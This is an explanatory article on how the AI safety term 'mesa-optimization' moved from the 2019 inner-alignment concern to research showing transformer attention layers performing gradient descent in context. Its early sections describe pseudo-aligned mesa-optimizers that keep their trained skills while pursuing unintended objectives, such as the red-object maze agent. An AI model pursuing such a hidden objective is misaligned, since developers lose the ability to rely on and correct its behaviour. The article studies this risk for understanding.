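# Mesa-optimization in in-context learning research: how a term from AI safety changed its meaning

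## What mesa-optimization meant in 2019, and what in-context learning is

In AI safety research, mesa-optimization means that training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. Five researchers coined the term in June 2019, and they worried that such a model might pursue an objective other than the one its developers trained it on. In-context learning, a term from language model research, means that a trained model gets better at a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The two ideas developed separately until December 2022, when machine learning researchers began to use "mesa-optimization" for networks that, in a single run, do something resembling gradient descent on the examples they receive. In this usage, the danger of an unintended objective is no longer the main point.

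### What counts as an optimizer

Developers train a neural network rather than writing its rules by hand. They choose a loss function, which measures how badly the network is doing, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the stored numbers that determine what it computes) until the loss is low. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) started from the question of whether a network that has been optimized in this way also optimizes for anything itself.

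Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. A planning program that compares possible plans also qualifies. A bottle cap doesn't, because it runs no search, even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle and an observer could describe it as maximizing the amount of water inside. The person who went through possible designs and chose the cap was the optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues thought that image classifiers were in general like the bottle cap, in that they were produced by optimization but did none themselves.

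The definition therefore depends on what happens inside a system, however it behaves. The 2019 paper acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether a given model qualifies, because there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer" and researchers had only limited means of reading a network's internals. Hubinger gave two reasons for defining the term this way in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). First, a model that searches for actions that serve an objective and a model that relies on a large stock of rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training, then quite differently in a new situation. Second, one cannot estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer without some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside.

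Hubinger's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that it contained mostly heuristics and not much search, so that although it looked like it was trying to win, winning was not an objective it used. The 2019 paper uses the term "behavioral objective" for the goal an observer could infer from a system's behavior alone, which even a brick has in a trivial sense.

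### Base and mesa

If training does produce a network that runs a search, there are two optimizers to keep apart. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer, and the loss or reward it optimizes the base objective. The trained network is the mesa-optimizer, and the criterion by which it chooses among its possible outputs is the mesa-objective. Programmers write down the base objective. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, which is simply whatever criterion happened to yield good performance in training. The relation between the two fits in two lines:

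$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\pi$ for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. On the right, a network with given weights picks the policy that does best by its own criterion, $O_{\text{mesa}}$ (assuming, for simplicity, that it picks perfectly). On the left, training picks weights by scoring the resulting policy. $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects the left-hand expression only through that policy, because training has no direct access to the criterion behind it. Once training is over, the base objective has no further influence on what the network does.

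*Risks from Learned Optimization* used biological evolution as an analogy, but warned that the comparison would not survive close scrutiny. Evolution selects organisms for genetic fitness, yet it produced human brains that plan and choose by their own standards, so people sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger told AXRP that humans were a meaningful example of mesa-optimizers but not a central one.

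A mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense is the whole neural network, considered as an algorithm that carries out some optimization process. It is one of many kinds of algorithm that training might find. The paper tries to prevent the misreading that a mesa-optimizer is a small agent inside the network pursuing its own goals. The base optimizer is also just a procedure, such as gradient descent, and does not decide to create a mesa-optimizer.

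The prefix "mesa" comes from an earlier proposal for an opposite of "meta". Hubinger and colleagues translate "meta" as "above" and "mesa" as "below". The translation is loose, since "mesa" is closer to "inside" in Greek, but it conveys the right relationship. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) explains the terms for lay readers as going one level up and one level down. A meta-optimizer is one level above the base optimizer and is meant to produce a good one, as a system that learns how best to tune gradient descent would. A mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer, which produces it.

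The two terms also differ in what the model is trained to do. In meta-optimization the task is to optimize, while mesa-optimization can occur whatever the task is. Developers may train a model to get through mazes or win at chess, and the model ends up performing optimization because this helps. The 2019 worry was mostly about developers who might get a learned optimizer without setting out to build one.

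This distinction was already unclear in places in 2019. Meta-learning means training a system across many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, and it can look like meta-optimization because the developers intend the system to learn. Yet Hubinger and colleagues wrote that some meta-learning research came closer than any other existing work to producing mesa-optimizers. They were referring to networks trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) whose creators claimed that the trained network ran its own learning procedure. One of these was RL². Two years later, Hubinger still could not say on the podcast AXRP whether it performed a search, because nobody was able to inspect the network to check.

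### When, and for what?

The paper addresses two questions: under what circumstances learned models will be optimizers, and, when one is, what its objective will be and how developers can align it.

On the question of when, the authors had arguments and no experiments. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules play it perfectly. Chess and Go have far too many positions for rules of that kind, and the best programs for them had a hand-coded search built in. A network trained to play chess well without one would plausibly have to learn something similar. The general point is that search adapts to the case at hand, and the authors put it into a small model. Suppose an environment has $N$ different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a model that applies $x$ bits of its own in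 every instance it meets, and it spreads the rest over all the instances. Each instance then receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

Only the training effort is divided by $N$. If, say, every bit of search at run time took 50 bits of training, building in search would be worthwhile once there were more than 50 instances. This is a toy model with questionable assumptions, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges, but it explains the paper's prediction that varied tasks would favor mesa-optimization. The paper also argues that a bias toward simple models should favor it, since a general search procedure takes less room to describe than a long list of responses. Pressure to run fast should work against it, because search takes time.

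The inner alignment problem is how to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the older problem of making the base objective match what the programmers actually want. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across situations in general. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so in these mazes "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may go to the blue door, as its developers hoped. It may also get lost, which is an ordinary failure of machine learning. Or it may navigate expertly to the red objects,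 which is pseudo-alignment. In that case the agent still has the skill it learned in training but uses it to pursue an unintended objective, so a more capable agent would only be better at reaching the wrong objects.

The safety concern arises only if a model is an optimizer and its objective differs from the base objective. A model that is not an optimizer has no mesa-objective that could be wrong. It can still fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, but there is less reason to expect its errors to push steadily in one direction, which is what Hubinger and colleagues said they ultimately feared. A mesa-optimizer whose objective robustly matched the base objective would pose no inner alignment problem, though developers would still face the outer one. The paper did list unintended optimization as a hazard in its own right, but it is a hazard because of what the system optimizes for. A slightly wrong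 base objective may do little harm in a model that follows heuristics within a narrow domain, but a good deal of harm in one that searches for extreme ways to satisfy it. Showing that a network contains an optimization process would therefore answer only one of the paper's two questions. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and were confident that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

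### In-context learning

A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. The paper did not refer to mesa-optimization in setting up its problem. The usual way to adapt such a model to a new task was fine-tuning, in which developers train it further on thousands of examples of that task, which changes its weights. GPT-3 could often manage with a handful of examples placed in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a typical prompt, "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". The model continues with "dog", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate.

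All of this happens in a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. The network turns the text into lists of numbers (vectors), and each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer before. These intermediate values, called activations, depend on the input, but the weights stay the same throughout the run. Whatever the model picks up from the three French words must therefore be in the activations, so it isn't available when the model runs on a new prompt without those words.

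Brown and colleagues described in-context learning as the inner loop of meta-learning. In the outer loop, training on an enormous body of text changes the model's weights. In the inner loop, the model adapts to the sequence in front of it within the forward pass. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or recognizes one from training. Recognition is plausible for the translation prompt, since a model trained on that much text has very likely seen French, and the examples may only indicate which of its existing abilities to use.

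Garg and colleagues found a way around the difficulty by leaving language behind. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, from scratch on nothing but small numerical puzzles. Theirs had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. For each puzzle they drew a random list of 20 numbers, $w$, which defines a linear function $f(x) = w^{\top}x$: multiply each entry of the input $x$ by the matching entry of $w$ and add up the results. The prompt consisted of inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a query input whose output was missing:

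$$(x_1, y_1),\ \ldots,\ (x_k, y_k),\ x_{\text{query}}, \qquad \text{with } y_i = w^{\top}x_i .$$

The network had to predict the missing number, and its loss was the squared difference between its prediction and the correct value. Since $w$ changed from prompt to prompt, the network could achieve a low loss only by inferring the function from the examples.

The transformer did nearly as well as possible. The best method for this problem is least squares, which finds the $w$ that fits the examples with the smallest total squared error. With 20 or more examples, least squares recovers the function exactly. The transformer's normalized error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best-fitting of the roughly 32 million versions of $w$ used in training would have left an expected error of around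 0.2. They concluded that the trained network encodes a learning algorithm of some kind. Accuracy alone is not enough to identify the algorithm, because several procedures produce the least-squares answer.

### Gradient descent and attention

Gradient descent is one of those procedures, and it is also the standard way to train neural networks. It starts with some guess at the weights, works out in which direction a small change would reduce the loss fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats. For the linear problem the loss over $k$ examples, and the step that follows from it, are

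$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(w^{\top}x_i - y_i\right)^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(w^{\top}x_i - y_i\right)x_i .$$

The bracket is the current error on example $i$. Each example moves $w$ in the direction that shrinks its own error, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. With a single unknown number $w$ and two examples, an input of 1 with output 3 and an input of 2 with output 6, the right answer is $w = 3$. If $w$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.2, the first three steps bring it to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Each step halves the remaining distance to 3.

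For a single step from $w = 0$, the errors are $-y_i$, and with $\eta = 1$ the new $w$ is the average of the products $y_i x_i$. Garg and colleagues used this average as one of the cruder baselines for their transformer. It did far worse than the transformer, so one plain step is far from solving their problem.

The other piece of machinery is attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer around it. In self-attention, the form that matters here, each position in the sequence has a vector, and the layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query expresses what a position is looking for, the key what a position can be found by, and the value what it passes on. To compute the output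 for one position, the layer takes the dot product of its query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every position it may draw on (multiply matching entries and add up), which gives a large number when the two vectors point the same way. It then adds up the values $v_i$, weighted by how well their keys matched:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

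Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer usually runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their results.

Training fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the scores $q^{\top}k_i$ depend on the input, so how a layer mixes its positions changes with every prompt. Vaswani and colleagues add the result to the vector already at each position, which is called a residual connection, so each layer makes a correction to what the previous layers have computed. Researchers who want exact results often drop the softmax and the scaling, which gives linear self-attention. The correction is then $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q)$,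 the sum over positions in the prompt of each value times the dot product of its key with the query.

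## The 2020 dispute over whether a learned learning algorithm counts

Alignment researchers were arguing in 2020 about whether a network that learns with fixed weights is a mesa-optimizer, more than two years before machine learning researchers matched linear self-attention to a step of gradient descent. The debate was mostly about recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Researchers had trained these networks by reinforcement learning on families of tasks, and the networks kept getting better at new tasks after training had stopped.

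### Learning in the hidden state

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, wanted a fast reinforcement learning algorithm and used a slow one to find it. Each trial began with a new task $M$, drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$, and the agent played several episodes of that task in a row. At every step the network received the current state $s$, its own last action $a$, the reward $r$ that this action had earned, and a flag $d$ that marked the end of an episode. The hidden state $h$ carried over between episodes and started afresh only with the next trial. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights $\theta$ to maximize the reward over the whole trial:

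$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{trial}}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big], \qquad (a_t,\ h_{t+1}) = \pi_{\theta}(s_t,\ a_{t-1},\ r_{t-1},\ d_{t-1},\ h_t).$$

The factor $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. As with in-context learning, whatever the agent learns about the current task has to be stored in the activations, here $h$. Because the score covers the whole trial, the agent benefits from exploring early.

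The simplest tasks were bandit problems, named after slot machines. The agent chooses among several arms, each with its own fixed probability of paying out, and has to find a good one without wasting too many pulls on bad ones. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network averaged 83.5 payouts, compared with 49.9 for random pulling and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method statisticians designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network fell behind, averaging 438.9 payouts to the index's 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index directly, it caught up. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the slow outer algorithm had failed to find it.

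The RL² experiments also included mazes, which the agent saw in first-person view. It had two episodes in each maze, with the target in the same place. In the best training run, its successful paths through small, unseen mazes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Sometimes it did not retain the target's location and explored again. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, still separates an inner from an outer learning stage in RL², but only in theory, because a single network is both the policy and the learner.

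In 2018 Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used much the same design to support a theory that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex by reinforcement learning, and that the prefrontal cortex then runs a second learning algorithm in its own activity. One of their tests was a two-armed bandit whose rewards went through stable and volatile periods. Like people, the network learned faster in the volatile periods, even though its weights no longer changed. From another test, they concluded that the network used a model of its environment to look ahead rather than merely repeating choices that had been rewarded, even though the algorithm that had trained it used no such model.

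### "Extremely basic" theory

In August 2020 Adam Scholl wrote about this work on a forum for alignment researchers, drawing on the 2018 paper and an interview with Botvinick. Botvinick said his team had not set out to build a learning algorithm inside the network, but one had appeared. The team thought this would happen whenever a system had memory, learned its weights by reinforcement learning and trained on a series of related tasks. Scholl called it a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends strongly toward it, which he found alarming. One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought that learning with frozen weights showed that mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid. The post became one of the highest-rated on the forum.

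Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the result followed from extremely basic theory. In a bandit problem the agent can't see which arm is best, so any good policy must depend on what has happened so far, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. Shah saw no fundamental difference between this and a network that plays Pong, which has to respond to where the ball is.

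Some arithmetic for the bandits bears him out. Duan and colleagues drew each payout probability uniformly between 0 and 1. If an arm has paid out $s$ times and failed $f$ times, the probability that it pays on the next pull is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

A player that ignores these counts wins half the time on average, whichever arms it pulls, and random pulling got the same result. A network that wins 83.5 times in 100 must be using its history somehow. Duan and colleagues had themselves described their set-up as a partially observable problem, in which the agent doesn't see which task it is in.

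Shah readily agreed that the network had learned a learning algorithm and that the learning took place in its activations, but he denied that this should change anyone's mind about mesa-optimization. If the term means that the weights encode a search, he argued, the experiments provided roughly zero evidence, since they showed good behavior and a policy can behave well without searching. If it means that a trained policy learns without gradient descent, any generally intelligent system produced by reinforcement learning would qualify, because learning quickly is part of intelligence. I think this is the strongest argument in the exchange because it works under either meaning.

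Nevan Wichers had already made the narrower point with an example. The network might be following a crude rule, such as choosing whichever arm had done best over the last ten steps nine times out of ten and choosing at random otherwise. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that researchers in this area had reason to think the networks did better than that, and that their activations tracked the quantities an ideal Bayesian player would need. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a later paper co-written by Wang and Botvinick, builds a research program in psychology on the finding that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. But in the bandit problem, the quantities an ideal player needs are just the counts $s$ and $f$ for each arm. A network can keep these counts without comparing candidate plans, so even a proof that it learns optimally would not show whether it searches.

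Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, sided with Shah. He wrote that none of the results were new and that they didn't show anything about the internal structure of the models, so they weren't really evidence about mesa-optimization. This puzzled Scholl, because the 2019 paper had called the same line of research the closest thing to mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, though, because the models could be a good place to look for an inner search without containing one.

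The look-ahead experiment gave Scholl a stronger argument, because planning ahead sounds much like search. He attributed the experiment to the RL² paper, but that paper contains no such test, and his description fits the work of Wang and colleagues. He also pointed out that the result had surprised experienced machine learning researchers, and Shah conceded that this counted against his own claim that they would find it obvious. Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah replied that on this view any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could make that more or less likely.

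### Search, control and learning

Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, responded with a post that tried to sort out what people meant. He had argued before, in *Selection vs Control*, that "optimization" covers two very different things. Selection means looking through possibilities and picking one. Control means steering toward a goal as events unfold, without a second try, as a thermostat or a guided missile does. The 2019 definition includes selection but not control, and Demski didn't want to restrict the word to either. A controller need not represent its goal anywhere, so an observer may have to infer one, and there may be no single correct answer.

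Demski applied this distinction to trained networks, calling the two cases mesa-search and mesa-control. He saw the appeal of worrying mainly about mesa-search, since a system that searches explicitly could model the world, including the process that trained it, and use that model to make sophisticated plans. A thermostat-like collection of heuristics seems much less worrying. But Demski also described mesa-learning, in which a network has learned a reinforcement learning algorithm, and this fits neither description well. Such a network may never search, yet it can adapt to new situations and produce clever behavior not seen in training.

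Demski then asked why people were so quick to see mesa-optimization in the bandit players and not in GPT-3, which also improves at a task while its weights are frozen. He thought one possible reason, that predicting text sounds harmless, was spurious. Another is that GPT-3 carries no hidden state forward and must reconstruct everything from the text at each step, but he wasn't sure why that should matter if it achieves the same thing.

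He had a more serious doubt about whether mesa-learning involves any optimization at all, which he explored with an example about the weather. Suppose it is usually sunny and rain always lasts exactly two days. A predictor that picks up this pattern has learned a fact about the weather, and nobody would say it contains a learner. Now suppose rain makes more rain likely. After one rainy day the predictor forecasts another, which already looks a little like learning from a single example. If longer wet spells are also more likely to continue, its forecasts of rain steadily improve as a wet spell goes on, even though its weights are frozen. Finally, suppose the rules themselves change over time, so that rain and sun alternate for a while, then follow a repeating pattern, then something else. To predict well, the system has to identify which pattern currently holds, and it starts to resemble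 a general-purpose learning algorithm. Yet it still just has a very good model of the weather, and nobody had to add another model inside it at any stage.

The formula for the bandit arms shows the same ambiguity. Applied to the weather, it gives a 4/6 chance of rain tomorrow if it has rained on three of the past four days. If it does rain tomorrow, the chance for the day after is 5/7. This can be described as a conditional probability that the system represents or as a learning rule that it applies.

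Demski's last doubt was whether GPT-3 was learning even in this weaker sense. Brown and colleagues had left open whether it merely recognizes tasks from its training, which Demski called "task location", and the blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that this was probably what happened with arithmetic. Demski found the boundary between task location and learning very fuzzy. When GPT-3 writes a literary parody of Harry Potter, it draws on a great deal that it learned in training, but it also does something new after a minimal demonstration. He wanted to keep the word "mesa-learner" for systems that have learned a general-purpose learning algorithm rather than a very good conditional model, and he said he had no idea which of the two the reinforcement learning experiments had produced.

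Demski thought the distinction mattered for safety because a system that only locates tasks is tightly constrained by its training data, while one that learns on the fly has more room to become good at pursuing something its developers didn't intend. Shah doubted that there was a sharp line, and compared the difference to that between warm and hot water rather than between water and ice. Demski agreed that it was a spectrum and revised his post to say that the experiments were only a small amount of evidence. Thinking the matter through had still made him expect inner alignment problems more than before.

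### Does predicting text require learning?

Demski had wondered why training would build a second learning algorithm inside a network when one was already training it from outside. Hubinger answered that gradient descent can update a model only after the model has acted. Suppose that no efficient policy can do well at a task without some computation $f$, and that the model needs the result of $f$ to choose its action. Gradient descent can't supply that result in time, so the model has to carry out $f$ itself, including when $f$ is a kind of learning.

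*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies* records the objections of Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper. He pointed out that an outer algorithm can update the weights after every step. Any lasting change in the model's knowledge has to appear in its next state, and by then gradient descent could have made the same change. Hubinger's argument therefore covered only what happens within one step, and Mikulik couldn't see how anything worth calling learning could happen there. He preferred a different explanation for the bandit players. Gradient descent moves the weights in small local steps, which may be a poor way to keep track of wins and losses, whereas activations can change however the task requires.

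Mikulik asked for an example of a task that requires learning within a single step. Hubinger suggested language modeling, because a model has to learn from the prompt what a person is trying to do in order to predict what they will write next. Mikulik agreed. He said that if a future GPT were given new mathematical definitions and asked for original proofs, it would certainly need to learn in the everyday sense, but this didn't mean it would contain a reinforcement learning algorithm. Hubinger replied that he had long thought language modeling met all the conditions for producing mesa-optimizers.

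Mikulik and Hubinger used the word "mesa-optimiser" somewhat differently. In an earlier discussion, Mikulik had admitted that he usually meant a model that is well described as pursuing a goal of its own, different from the one it was trained on, though he knew that the term strictly required an optimizer. When he later asked Hubinger which meaning he intended, Hubinger said he definitely meant something that mechanistically implements search. Hubinger thought a bag of heuristics probably wouldn't count unless it guided a planning process, and he wasn't sure whether humans would count.

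## The 2022 result: an attention layer that acts like a step of gradient descent

In August 2022, Garg and colleagues showed that a transformer could learn linear functions from its prompt, but they could not tell which algorithm it was running. They suggested looking inside the network to find out. Before the end of the year, two other groups had each proposed gradient descent as a candidate.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) suggested in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer encodes a small model in its activations and updates that model as new examples appear in the prompt. They worked out by hand how a chain of transformer layers could perform one step of gradient descent, and their trained transformers made much the same predictions as least squares. It remained unclear whether training ever produces anything like that chain. *Transformers Learn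 In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), first posted in December 2022, gave a construction that needs only one layer of linear self-attention, which is small enough to compare with a trained layer weight by weight. This paper also brought the word "mesa-optimizer" into this line of research.

### Changing the data instead of the weights

Gradient descent changes weights, and a forward pass changes none. To get around this, one has to keep two sets of weights apart. The transformer's own weights stay fixed after training. The weights $W$ belong to a small linear model, $y = Wx$, which is not stored anywhere and serves only to describe what the transformer does. Its loss $L(W)$ is the squared error on the $N$ examples in the prompt, as in the linear problem of Garg and colleagues, except that $W$ is now a matrix, so that an output may consist of several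 numbers. One step of gradient descent changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

After the step, the model predicts $(W + \Delta W)x_i$ for example $i$. Von Oswald and colleagues moved the new part of this prediction over to the target:

$$L(W + \Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta y_i)\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta y_i = \Delta W x_i .$$

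A gradient descent step gives the same loss if it leaves the weights $W$ unchanged and instead subtracts from each target the amount that the updated model would have added to its prediction. The targets then shrink toward the remaining error. A transformer can change the targets this way because each of its layers adds a correction to the vector at every position.

Proposition 1 of the paper supplies the matrices that make a linear attention layer add this particular correction. Each position in the prompt holds one example, input and output together, as a single vector $(x_j, y_j)$. The matrices pick out $x_i$ as the key of example $i$, $x_j$ as the query of position $j$, and the current error $W_0x_i - y_i$ as the value, where $W_0$ is the small model's starting point. A last matrix multiplies the result by $\eta/N$. The layer then adds to the output entry at position $j$

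$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^{\top}x_j) = -\Delta W x_j ,$$

which turns $(x_j, y_j)$ into $(x_j, y_j - \Delta y_j)$. The dot product $x_i^{\top}x_j$ measures how similar two inputs are, and each example passes on its error in proportion to that similarity.

The layer applies the same operation to the query. The query's position holds the query input and, in place of the unknown output, $-W_0x_{\text{query}}$, which is 0 if the small model's weights start at zero. The layer subtracts $\Delta W x_{\text{query}}$ from that entry. Reversing the sign of the result gives $(W_0 + \Delta W)x_{\text{query}}$, the prediction of a linear model after one step of training on the prompt.

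### A worked example

Suppose the prompt contains two examples, an input of 1 with output 2 and an input of 2 with output 4, and the query is 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. Let the small model start from a weight of 0, with a learning rate of 0.2. One step of gradient descent gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{0.2}{2}\,(2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2) = 1,$$

and a weight of 1 applied to the query predicts 3. The attention layer can get there without ever working out the weight. It multiplies the query by each key, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these scores to weigh the two outputs:

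$$\frac{0.2}{2}\,(2\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 6) = 3.$$

Both calculations add up the same products and differ only in the order of multiplication. (In the paper's construction the values are the errors, −2 and −4, so the query's entry becomes −3 and the final change of sign makes it 3.)

A second layer with the same matrices works on the numbers that the first has left behind, and it performs a second step:

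| | Weight of the small model | Examples | Query position | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| After two layers | 1.5 | (1, 0.5), (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, so five layers would predict about 5.8. The second column shows the weight to help the reader, but the network holds only the numbers to the right of that column.

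A learning rate of 0.4 would have reached 6 in one step, but the ideal rate depends on the prompt. If the second example had been an input of 3 with output 6, the ideal rate would have been 0.2. The rate is set by the layer's matrices and is the same for every prompt, so training can at best find one that works well on average.

### What training finds

The construction shows that a layer could work this way. To test whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer from scratch on random regression problems. Each prompt had 10 examples, and each input was a list of 10 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A new random linear function for each prompt supplied the outputs, without noise. The loss was the layer's squared error on the query. They repeated the training with five random seeds and compared the trained layers with one step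 of gradient descent from zero, using the learning rate that did best over 10,000 problems.

The trained layer ended up with the same loss as a single gradient step, about 0.2. Least squares, the best method, would have brought the loss to zero here.

Next they tested whether the layer and the gradient step produce the same linear model on a given prompt. They measured how each one's prediction changes as the query changes, which for a linear model gives its weights. They then compared the two results using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity rose to about 1 during training.

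Two procedures can make the same predictions and still work differently inside, as the paper acknowledges, so the more telling tests concern the layer's matrices and its behavior on unfamiliar input. Only certain products of the matrices affect the output, and scaling one product up and the other down can leave the output unchanged. After von Oswald and colleagues corrected for this, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. A layer built from the average of the two sets had the same loss as either, which would not normally happen if the two solutions were unrelated.

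The layer also failed in the same cases as gradient descent. On inputs larger than any in training, both got worse in the same way, because a learning rate that suits inputs between −1 and 1 overshoots on larger ones. When von Oswald and colleagues applied the layer repeatedly to its own output, which it had not been trained to do, it quickly diverged, and so did repeated gradient steps. When they scaled each update to three quarters of its size, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps. Because any good method will find the right answer but few will fail in the same way, these shared failures are better evidence than shared successes that the layer acts like gradient descent.

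The much larger transformer of Garg and colleagues had a similar weakness. With 40 examples, tripling the hidden weights $w$ raised its error from 0.0006 to 0.028, while tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Least squares would have been exact in both cases, but a method with a fixed learning rate is especially sensitive to the size of the inputs. This does not prove that the transformer used such a method, because large inputs may disturb a trained network for other reasons.

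The match depended on how many different problems the layer was trained on. A layer trained repeatedly on the same 128 problems did not come to resemble gradient descent, while one trained on a few thousand matched it almost perfectly.

This is the best case for saying that a trained network contains an optimizer. In the 2020 debate, Shah and Hubinger had objected that good behavior on bandit problems revealed nothing about what happened inside the networks. Here the evidence comes from the layer's weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer only to predict correctly, and its learned matrices carry out a step of gradient descent on a loss defined by the examples in the prompt. They had suspected that a gradient step was the best that such a layer could do, and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved it for one layer of linear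 self-attention. The result therefore isn't an accident of five training runs, but the proof also means that a layer this small had few alternatives if it trained well.

### Deeper networks and GD++

One step of gradient descent can't fully explain in-context learning, even for linear functions, because the transformer of Garg and colleagues did far better than a single plain step. An explanation based on gradient descent therefore needs deeper networks, but plain gradient descent doesn't match their behavior either. Networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and the networks' models moved away from those of gradient descent as training went on.

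Von Oswald and colleagues found that a modified algorithm, which they named GD++, described these networks well. It changes the inputs as well as the targets:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is one adjustable number. Ordinary gradient descent is slow when the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, and then hardly anything happens along the shallow ones. The change to the inputs evens out the slopes. If $\lambda$ is the steepness in some direction, it becomes $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, for instance, steepnesses of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, so the ratio between them drops from 4 to about 1.8. A linear attention layer can make this change with the same head that performs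 the gradient step, because the value vectors have room for the inputs next to the errors.

For a network that ran the same layer twice, GD++ with a single tuned $\gamma$ matched the trained model almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar inputs, and averaging the trained and constructed matrices again did not hurt performance. The same held for a network that ran one layer ten times. To match a network of five layers with separate matrices, GD++ needed a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer. The predictions then matched closely and the loss came near zero. But averaging the matrices now usually made the network worse, and the predictions matched less closely on inputs far outside the training range. There is therefore good evidence that the five-layer network computes what GD++ computes, but weaker evidence that it does so by the same steps.

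Blaine, who runs the interest group AI Safety Tokyo, criticized this part of the paper in a blog post, *Gradient descent in activation space*. Blaine suspected that GD++ was found by searching through possible algorithms until one fitted. Each new adjustable number makes a fit easier to get. Blaine also wondered why the one-layer network learned plain gradient descent if GD++ is better and training can find it.

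The construction explains the second point. A layer changes inputs and targets at the same time, so only a later layer can use the improved inputs. The change to the inputs could therefore affect the prediction only in a network with at least two layers.

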